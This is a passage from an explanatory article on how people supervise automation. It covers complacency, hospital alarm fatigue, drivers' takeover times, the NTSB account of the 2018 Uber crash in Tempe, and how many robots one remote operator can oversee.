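| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next. Some experiments tested it with questions, and others inferred it from mistakes such as following wrong advice. More automation generally improved results while the automation worked, but left people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over. The effect on workload is the least certain, since six experiments found lower workload with more automation, two found higher workload and four found no difference.

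The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. The average tau was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it broke down. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured recovery from a breakdown, so the −0.90 must come from very few of them. The explanation is still plausible, because people who have to choose what to do need to keep track of what is going on. A bookkeeper who is told that an invoice does not match its order and decides what to do about it should be better prepared to take over than one who watches the agent decide.

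### Is complacency a fault?

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that definitions of complacency generally involve a person monitoring less often than they should, with failures as a result. Calling someone complacent therefore requires knowing how often they should have looked. A missed fault is not enough evidence, because a person with three tasks who divides their attention as well as anyone could will still miss some faults.

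Checking less can be the right decision. A careful check by the bookkeeper costs $2.50 and catches 90% of errors, which cost $500 each, so checking saves money only if more than about 0.56% of payments are wrong. If only 0.2% are wrong, the bookkeeper's time is better spent on the accounts.

The true error rate is hard to know. The bookkeeper in the first section saw forty correct payments in a row, which is compatible with an error rate as high as 7%. Being 95% confident that the rate was below 0.56% would take about 540 correct payments in a row, all properly checked. A bookkeeper who then stopped checking would not notice if the agent got worse. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy people may do something like this, relying on their earlier judgement of the automation instead of tracking its current performance. This saves effort and does no harm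 until the automation changes.

In the reliability experiment, people whose automation varied in reliability caught far more faults but did not do significantly worse on the joystick or fuel tasks. This counts against a purely rational explanation, because the others could apparently have watched the meters more closely without doing much worse on their other tasks. Watching more closely might have taken more effort, which the researchers did not report measuring. Telling people to try harder is unlikely to solve the problem in any case. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds complacency among both experts and beginners, and reports that simple practice does not overcome it.

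### From the laboratory to real work

Most jobs are very different from watching a single pointer on a clock face. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, though they still missed signals. But when Jerison had people watch three displays at once, their performance fell from the first signal. The chapter describes the conflict as perplexing and does not resolve it.

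Watching a car drive itself, the safety driver's job in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, seems closer to Mackworth's test. People in a simulated partly automated car detected fewer hazards as a 40-minute drive went on, and did worse when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress. However, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies of partly automated driving found unsuitable levels of mental workload, while others found levels similar to those of manual driving.

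The sharpest dispute is over whether the trade-off holds for expert operators. Most of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used students. Only three used experts, though they showed much the same pattern. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested experienced operators on realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues accept that the degree of automation had no effect there, but deny that the study was a proper test of the lumberjack effect.

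In a response to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they regard these systems as essentially unpredictable. They would rather derive design principles from observations of complex work. Observation would be a slow way to learn about failures that hardly ever happen, but it is fair to ask for evidence from control rooms before assuming that results from students with joysticks apply there.

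## Hospital alarms and electronic alerts

Hospital staff usually get too many requests for help, which is the opposite of the problem faced by people who watch reliable automation. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a heart rate or oxygen level leaves its set range, and electronic record systems show an alert when a doctor orders a drug that may be unsafe. Staff who get too many of these signals may respond late or not at all, which clinicians call alarm fatigue or alert fatigue.

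*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a death in 2010 at a prestigious American medical centre. The monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

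### Thresholds and base rates

A monitor sounds an alarm when a reading passes a threshold. Readings tend to be more abnormal in dangerous events than in safe ones, but they are uncertain evidence of danger. Lowering the threshold causes fewer misses (dangerous events without an alarm) but more false alarms.

Suppose 1 event in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm sounds for 95% of dangerous events and 5% of safe ones. In 100,000 events, it sounds for 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only about 1.9% of the 5,090 alarms signal real danger. The alarm is fairly accurate, but safe events are so common that even 5% of them far outnumber the dangerous ones.

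Raising the threshold improves that share, but more dangerous events are then missed. The table assumes that readings for safe and dangerous events follow separate bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Real alarms | False alarms | Dangerous events missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 4,995 | 5 | 1.9% |
| Medium | 83 | 999 | 17 | 7.7% |
| High | 58 | 100 | 42 | 37% |

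The rule for when the bookkeeper should object to a payment also works for setting an alarm's threshold. The low threshold is best if a miss does about 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the medium one if it does about 100 times as much, and the high one if it does about nine times as much. When a patient's life is at stake, the low threshold can easily seem right.

But this calculation assumes that staff respond equally well however many alarms they hear. If nurses reach 70% of the real alarms in time at the low threshold, they help about 67 patients. At the medium threshold, the monitor misses 12 more dangerous events, but nurses would still help more patients if they reached over 80% of the real alarms in time.

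### Alarms on the ward

Drew and colleagues recorded all 2,558,760 monitor alarms on 77 intensive care beds at the University of California, San Francisco, over 31 days. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which the researchers put at 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Even a patient brushing their teeth can set off a false heart-rhythm alarm. Four nurse researchers compared 12,671 of the recorded heart-rhythm alarms with the underlying signals and judged 88.8% of them false.

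Even a correct alarm may require no action. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Researchers therefore also count actionable alarms, which require someone to intervene. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms* reports that less than 23% of alarms in intensive care are actionable.

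The share of alarms that are critical can be far lower on ordinary wards. Bonafide and colleagues filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 patients at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), 11,745 alarms sounded and almost all were valid, but only 50, or 0.4%, were critical. The median response time was 10.4 minutes for all alarms, but nurses responded to the critical ones in about a minute on average. They could evidently tell many of the critical alarms from the rest.

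Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that the fastest responses came from nurses who were early in their shift, had less than a year's experience, or had only one patient. Nurses also responded faster if they had already dealt with an alarm that needed intervention. Fatigue could explain the slower responses, but experienced nurses may also have learned which alarms can wait.

In three Swedish emergency departments, the number of alarms seemed to have little effect on how quickly staff confirmed the most serious ones. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found that staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity alarms after 132 seconds. The urban and academic departments had an alarm every 30 seconds on average. If the measured association holds at higher rates, doubling the number of alarms there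 would add about one second to the response time for high-severity alarms and 25 seconds for low-severity ones. Even this may overstate the effect of the alarms themselves, because a crowded department produces more alarms and also leaves staff less time to confirm them, and an observational study cannot separate the two effects.

### When overriding an alert is correct

Clinicians override most drug-safety alerts, dismissing the alert and continuing with the order. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites override rates of 49% to 96%. An override is correct if the alert is irrelevant or the doctor has information that the software lacks, so these rates are not necessarily a sign of alert fatigue, although they are often taken as one.

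*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that intensive care staff override about 90% of drug interaction alerts, and that 84% of these overrides seem appropriate. Out of 100 alerts, staff therefore accept 10, rightly override about 76 and wrongly override about 14. If staff were right to accept all 10, they responded properly to 10 of the 24 alerts that mattered, a catch rate of about 41%. In that case, the 10% acceptance rate greatly understates how well staff respond to important alerts, though they still wrongly override more than half of them.

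Making alerts harder to override can also do harm. The systematic review describes an alert that was almost a "hard stop" (doctors could barely override it) and caused clinically important delays to treatment. In the break-even rule, this harm is the loss *M* from blocking a correct action.

### Too much work or too many alerts?

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). Clinicians might have too much information to sort through, or they might gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. A clinic should remove uninformative alerts if clinicians have too much information, but changing an alert's appearance might be enough if they have stopped noticing it.

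The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts. They accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders and less than 1% of the drug alerts. The reminders are more informative because the acceptance rate for drug alerts was so low that it could hardly fall further.

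Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, which are reminders the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The numbers of patients and visits per year made no detectable difference. But yearly totals are a crude measure of workload, because a clinician who works two busy days a week may see fewer patients than one who works five quiet days.

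If each extra reminder per visit really causes a 30% drop in the acceptance rate, adding reminders can eventually reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Suppose a clinician accepts 30% of reminders when there is one per visit. The rate would fall to 21% with two per visit, 14.7% with three and 10.3% with four. Per 100 visits, the clinician would accept 30 reminders with one per visit, 42 with two, 44 with three and 41 with four, so the fourth reminder lowers the total. The median clinician in the study was already getting 3.2 per visit.

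However, we cannot tell from the records whether the reminders caused the drop. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, and those who got more reminders may have had more complicated patients. Ignoring reminders could also increase both their number and the share that are repeats, since an ignored reminder may well come back at the patient's next visit. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which does not fit simple overload. The researchers suspect this was due to some unmeasured difference between patients.

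Ancker and colleagues found little sign that people stop noticing an alert over time. Of the only six newly introduced reminders they could follow, one showed acceptance peaking early and then falling. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came in later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But Ancker and colleagues also cite a study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are too few to rule out such a decline for other alerts.

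Once clinicians had overridden a drug alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats that year, so the repeats rarely changed their decisions. They may have overridden them out of habit, or because they had no reason to change their minds.

### Compliance and reliance

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, distinguishes two ways people can respond to an alarm system, compliance and reliance. Compliance is the tendency to act when the alarm sounds. Reliance is the tendency not to act while it is silent, which usually means not checking. A bookkeeper complies with an agent by examining the payments it flags, and relies on it by not checking the rest.

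Compliance should depend on how often the alarm is right when it sounds, and reliance on how often the patient is safe when it is silent. With the low threshold in the example, only 1.9% of alarms are right, but the patient is safe more than 99.99% of the time when there is no alarm. A nurse could reasonably respond slowly to alarms and still trust their absence completely.

In practice, false alarms can damage both compliance and reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a report they published as a journal article in 2007. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was hard to read, and pressed a key if the gauge's value left the safe range, which it did in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no help. Each of the other three groups had a different voice alert.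 One alert was always right, one gave 32 false alarms but no misses, and one had 32 misses but no false alarms. Both faulty alerts were therefore right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

The aid with misses did not reduce compliance. When it sounded, students reported the failure in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds, longer than those with no aid (0.91 seconds). The false-alarm group was also the worst at telling failures from normal readings.

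Students whose aid gave false alarms but never missed a failure had no need to check the gauge before the aid sounded. They seem to have checked it anyway, since they made larger joystick errors than students with the perfect aid. False alarms hurt performance more than misses did on the gauge task, which the aid was meant to help with, and at least as much on the joystick task, where the two faulty aids did not differ significantly.

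However, the false-alarm aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so students could expect it nearly every time and may have looked at the gauge in advance. Dixon and colleagues point out that students who did this should have responded faster, not slower. Other experiments have found that misses can reduce compliance too. The gauge also failed in half the trials, whereas only one alarm in 235 was critical on the Philadelphia ward, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be there.

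### How reliable an aid has to be

Wickens and Dixon (2007) compared results from many experiments and estimated that an aid has to be right about 70% of the time before people do better with it than without it. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They estimated the threshold at 65% from 12 studies, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. Because that interval includes 50%, an aid that is right half the time might help or harm.

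Reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those where it correctly gives no alarm. This measure can be very misleading when events are rare. In the example, an alarm that never sounded would be 99.9% reliable. The low-threshold alarm is 95% reliable, far above either estimate, although 98% of its alarms are false.

Rein and colleagues found this problem in software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The software passed the 65% mark when they counted every time it correctly gave no warning, but failed when they left those cases out. The share of alerts that are real would be a more useful measure for a controller or a nurse, but Rein and colleagues could not find a reliable minimum for it.

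### Reducing the number of alarms

Hospitals can often remove a large share of their alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* describes a hospital study in which widening the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by 15% cut non-actionable alarms by 43% without compromising safety. Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) quotes staff who advise addressing the most frequent alerts first, since an alert that appears constantly is unlikely to be very useful.

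Another method is to sound the alarm only if the abnormal reading lasts. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less, so a short delay would have removed most of them. A delay also postpones real alarms, and it does not stop alerts about the equipment. *From perception to response* describes a system of wearable sensors that waited at least 14 minutes before reporting an abnormal reading. Of its 972 alerts, 878 were technical, and reviewers judged 33 of the other 94 to be real.

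It is harder to show that staff respond better afterward. Ancker and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts at first and 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant ones. Removing half of the alerts, all of them ones the pharmacists would have overridden anyway, would produce the same fall, because they would then accept 7 of 50 alerts instead of 7 of 100. The fall therefore doesn't show that the pharmacists paid more attention.

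A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units introduced a system that showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations, with the order in which units received it chosen at random. With the system in place, patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, after adjustment for differences between patients and units. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that patients also spent less time in intensive care, and that staff properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations they did give.

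This is good evidence for showing only the alerts that matter, but weaker evidence for cutting existing alerts, because only five of the nine units had used drug-interaction alerts before. The other four went from no alerts to a few, and the overall result combines both changes.

Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, tested whether hospitals could use fewer of the alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets out of a bed or chair. Earlier research had found that 52% of these alarms were false and that nurses took an average of 65 seconds to respond if they were not already in the room. By then the patient may already have fallen. The researchers randomly assigned 18 Melbourne wards to reduce or eliminate the alarms, and randomised when each ward would change.

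Before the trial, a committee from the hospitals decided how many falls the alarms would have to prevent to justify their cost, the staff time they took and the sleep they disturbed. It settled on 2 falls per 1,000 bed days. Wards with the usual number of alarms averaged about 10 falls per 1,000 bed days, so the committee was prepared to accept about a fifth more falls.

Reducing the alarms was associated with 0.22 more falls per 1,000 bed days, and eliminating them with 0.90 more. Neither difference was statistically significant. The upper confidence limit for reducing them fell just below the committee's margin, so reducing them met the trial's criterion for being no worse than usual care. The limit for eliminating them was 3.68, too high to meet that criterion. Patients on the wards that eliminated the alarms reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often but did not rate their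 sleep as better overall.

Because wards were assigned at random, this is much stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of busy and quiet wards. However, many wards did not follow the plan. Wards assigned to reduce their alarms were within the target range in 22 of 45 monthly records, and wards assigned to eliminate them were within it in 29 of 45. This probably made the groups more alike, which would make it easier to conclude that fewer alarms did no harm.

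A hospital that removes alerts indiscriminately can lose useful ones. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* evaluated a single alert for patients with bacterial sinusitis. While the system recorded when the alert would have appeared but did not show it, 7% of patients got the best antibiotic treatment. Once doctors could see the alert, 30% did. Other care for sinusitis hardly changed, which suggests that the alert was responsible, although the researchers did not randomise who saw it. Doctors took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge the alert and bypassed it only 58 times out of 3,037. Yet 70% of patients did not get the best treatment, so how often doctors bypass or override alerts does not prove whether their decisions are good.

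## Drivers asked to take back the wheel

A driver whose car can no longer steer itself may have only a few seconds to respond, whereas a nurse might take ten minutes to answer a routine alarm without doing harm. A takeover request is the car's call for the driver to resume control. The time budget is how long the driver has after that request before it is too late to help, for example because the car has hit an obstacle.

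Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in when needed, even if the car doesn't request it. At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film until the car requests a takeover.

### From the warning to a steady car

After a request, the driver has to notice the signal, look up, understand what is happening, choose what to do, and get hands and feet back to the controls. The driver then brakes or steers, and finally has to steady the car. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* groups these stages into three periods. The first, *T*₁, covers looking at the road and starting to reach for the wheel. The second, *T*₂, lasts until the driver is physically steering or braking, and the third, *T*₃, until the car's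 movement is back within its normal range. A takeover is feasible if

*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ ≤ (*d*<sub>hazard</sub> − *d*<sub>safe</sub>) / *v*,

where *d*<sub>hazard</sub> is the distance to the hazard, *d*<sub>safe</sub> is the distance the car must keep from it, and *v* is the car's speed. At 100 km/h, a car that detects an obstacle 250 metres ahead and must stay 50 metres clear of it has a time budget of 7.2 seconds.

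Most researchers stop measuring takeover time before the car is steady. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines it as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. A driver can make that input quickly and still brake or steer dangerously.

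On real roads, danger often keeps growing after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance, many of whom stepped in without a request. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. They estimate that the median conflict took 2.1 seconds to resolve and that about a quarter lasted more than five.

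Some of this follows from how braking works. A car closing at 10 metres per second on another 25 metres ahead has a time to collision of 2.5 seconds. Its driver can avoid a crash by reducing the closing speed at a little over 2 m/s². But the time to collision rises only when that rate exceeds the square of the closing speed divided by the gap, which here is 4 m/s². With gentler braking, the time to collision keeps falling at first, even if the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. Still, a driver who has just touched the brake is not yet out of danger, and a time budget has to allow for the rest of the manoeuvre.

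### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies involving a total of 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions, averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

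To find out what makes drivers faster or slower, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Condition | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 seconds |
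| Request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 seconds |
| Any request, compared with none | −0.58 seconds |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 second |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipated requests, and sound or vibration each come from five studies or fewer. Age had no consistent effect.

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control when nothing was urgent. The drivers took much longer than those in earlier research, and their times were longer and more variable when they had been reading a newspaper than when they had been monitoring the car. According to Wang and Zhou, the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Drivers with more time probably take longer because they don't have to hurry, and they may check the mirrors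 or adjust the seat before taking over.

These times show how much drivers differ when nobody hurries them, so University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) advises designers to consider the whole range as well as the average. The times do not show how long people need, because a driver who took 25 seconds with nothing at stake might have taken five with a lorry stopped ahead.

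Nearly all of the 129 studies used simulators, where drivers often have good reason to expect a request. Participants in some newer experiments had good reason to expect one too. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took over, while participants were busy with a memory task. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), which compared budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds, the 37 participants started a side task about a minute before the request. A driver on a real motorway might go for hours without a request. Anticipation and practice both shorten takeover times, so drivers probably respond faster in experiments like these than they would on a long, uneventful journey.

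Mean takeover times leave out participants who never responded, which makes drivers look faster. But people in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, so they may not hurry. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, though the people in those cars may have been watching the road more closely than ordinary drivers do.

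### What a few more seconds are worth

In the break-even rule, the value of asking is proportional to the catch rate, *h*, which for a driver is the probability of responding correctly before the time budget runs out. As an illustration, suppose that every response is correct and that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. Most drivers then respond fairly quickly, but a few take very long. Let the median be 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm 0.5. The mean is then 2.8 seconds, close to the average that Zhang and colleagues found. The probability of a response within *b* seconds is

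Φ(ln(*b* / 2.5) / 0.5),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

| Time budget | Drivers who respond within it | Drivers who respond with at least two seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 83% | 33% |
| 7 seconds | 98% | 92% |
| 10 seconds | 99.7% | 99% |

If drivers need two seconds to brake or steady the car after their first response, the last column is the more realistic catch rate. If a crash would cost $100,000, extending the budget from four seconds to seven prevents an average loss of about $59,000 per real hazard. Extending it from seven to ten prevents only about $7,000 more.

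The mean takeover time is a poor guide to safety because late responses cause crashes. If takeover times had the same mean but a log standard deviation of 0.8, the median driver would respond faster, in 2.1 seconds, but 6.3% of drivers would take more than seven seconds, compared with 2.0% in the original example. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their meta-analysis therefore cannot establish a safe time budget.

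To give drivers more time to take over, the car has to predict hazards from farther away. At 100 km/h, it travels 111 metres in four seconds and 278 metres in ten. Its sensors are less reliable at the longer distance, and more hazards will clear before the car reaches them, such as when a slow lorry changes lanes. Earlier requests are therefore more likely to be false alarms.

Suppose that half of the requests made four seconds ahead are for hazards that need the driver, compared with one in five at seven seconds and one in 20 at ten. For every 100 such hazards, the car would make 200, 500 or 2,000 requests. Moving from four seconds to seven would take about five extra requests for each additional driver who responds with two seconds left. Moving from seven to ten would take about 200. If the false alarms at ten seconds also led drivers to ignore 8% of requests, drivers would respond in time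 to fewer hazards than at seven seconds.

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that longer time budgets improve takeovers up to a point and then make them worse. They cite a warning by Huang and Pitts that drivers may mistake early requests for false alarms and not respond. The review does not estimate where the decline begins, and some of the research it cites suggests only that the benefit levels off.

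Researchers often test a budget of 7 seconds, but the studies in the review recommend budgets from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the recommended budgets left drivers 6.0 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so most of the budget came after the driver's first response. Liang and colleagues would prefer that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. For instance, a car that detected its driver holding a phone might ask earlier.

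Some cars request a takeover far too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations their steering systems could not handle. One requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. In the lognormal example, only about one driver in 700 responds within 0.56 seconds, so drivers of these cars would have to notice the problem themselves.

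### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined the car's data and videos. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

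| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The system kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, about 74 metres from the point of impact |
| 1.2 | The system recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
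| 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounded as the system began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system tracked the woman for more than four seconds before it recognised the emergency. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost track of where she was heading. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

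Uber had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator during it. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an alarm at the start of the delay would have been too late for a full stop, because the car needed 2.1 seconds of maximum braking. Braking during the delay could still have reduced the force of the impact, but Uber had programmed the system to brake hard only when that would prevent a collision, not when it would just make one less severe.

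The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving, partly to avoid interference between the radars. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that the car's sensors worked perfectly. The warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

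The operator was streaming a television show and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. One glance, on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap, lasted 26.5 seconds. The NTSB called this prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Yet about 19 minutes before the crash, the operator had taken control within three seconds of an alert that the automation was disengaging. In the emergency, the car gave no alert until it was far too late.

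The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, and that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. To stop before reaching her, the operator would have had to start braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, or within 3.5 seconds of the radar's first detection. In the lognormal example, 29% of drivers respond within 1.9 seconds and 75% within 3.5. An operator watching the road with hands hovering over the wheel, as Uber required, should have been faster than the drivers in that example, but might still not have stopped in time.

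The NTSB found that the crash probably happened because the operator was distracted by the phone and failed to monitor the road and the automated system. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Other contributing factors were that the pedestrian, who was impaired by drugs, crossed away from a crosswalk, and that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

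About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely checked the videos from inside the cars. The phone explains why this operator missed the woman, but Uber had also made one person's attention almost the only protection against a hazard that its system could not recognise. When testing resumed, Uber put a second operator back in each car, kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on, and installed cameras that trigger an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also phased out the one-second delay and allowed its system to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable.

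### Stopping without the driver

A late response doesn't have to cause a crash if the car can stop safely by itself. In the example with a seven-second budget, about 8% of drivers have not responded when two seconds remain. If each failure leads to a $100,000 crash, the average loss per real hazard is about $8,300. If the car stops safely instead, at a cost of $500 in delay and inconvenience, the average loss falls to about $41.

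The driver's help is then worth much less, because a successful takeover saves at most $500. The car can leave the driver alone in many doubtful cases where it would otherwise have to ask. This works only if the stop is safe. A car stopped in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and the fault that made the car ask for help may also affect its ability to stop.

*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car that let its driver recline and, on some drives, sleep. To request a takeover, it raised the backrest, displayed a message and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds, then continuously for the last five. After 30 seconds, the car stopped.

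A car can also start to act while it is still alerting the driver to take over. In the system from *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions*, if the time budget is shorter than the expected takeover time, the car makes its warning more urgent and immediately starts to brake, steady itself in its lane or avoid the collision. Uber's test car had a simpler fallback for planned handovers, such as at the edge of the mapped area. It alerted the operator in advance and slowed down gradually if the operator didn't take over.

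UN Regulation No. 157, as adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, requires a car to wait at least ten seconds after a takeover request before it begins to stop on its own, except after a severe failure. In the lognormal example, 99.7% of drivers would have responded by then. The car has to keep driving safely while it waits, so it must either ask well before it reaches its limits or be able to handle whatever happens in those ten seconds. The ability to stop safely is even more important for a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, although a remote operator may be able to help.

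## One operator for many vehicles, from drones to robotaxis

Unlike a driver asked to take back the wheel, a remote operator can supervise several vehicles, because each needs help only some of the time. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise at a given standard of performance. If fan-out is low, a company that removes the drivers from its cars has to hire almost as many remote operators.

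### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimated fan-out from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably unattended. Interaction time is how long one intervention takes, including the time the person needs to understand the problem.

Suppose a delivery robot works well for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help. In each cycle of 75 seconds, it takes up 15 seconds of the operator's time, or one-fifth. Five such robots would keep the operator fully occupied:

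fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 60 / 15 + 1 = 5.

While the operator helps one robot, the other four keep working.

Interaction time is hard to measure because operators spend much of it thinking. An operator who moves the controls for five seconds may have spent ten seconds working out what to do. Olsen and Goodrich therefore suggest giving people more robots than they can handle, counting how many they keep active on average, and solving the equation for interaction time. If an operator keeps only four of the delivery robots active, each intervention must take 60 / (4 − 1) = 20 seconds. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood later developed this way of measuring the effort of an interaction.

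The equation gives a best case because it assumes that the robots need help one at a time and that an intervention takes equally long however many robots there are. In practice, an operator with more robots takes longer to choose which one to help and to recall what that robot was doing. Olsen and Goodrich think the effort of relearning each robot's situation is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. People lose time in a similar way when they return to interrupted work.

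Fan-out can also rise by accident, without the robots getting more done. A robot that drives at half speed takes twice as long to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time doubles. Distrust shortens neglect time, because an operator who doubts a robot will step in before it needs help.

### Four drones and one operator

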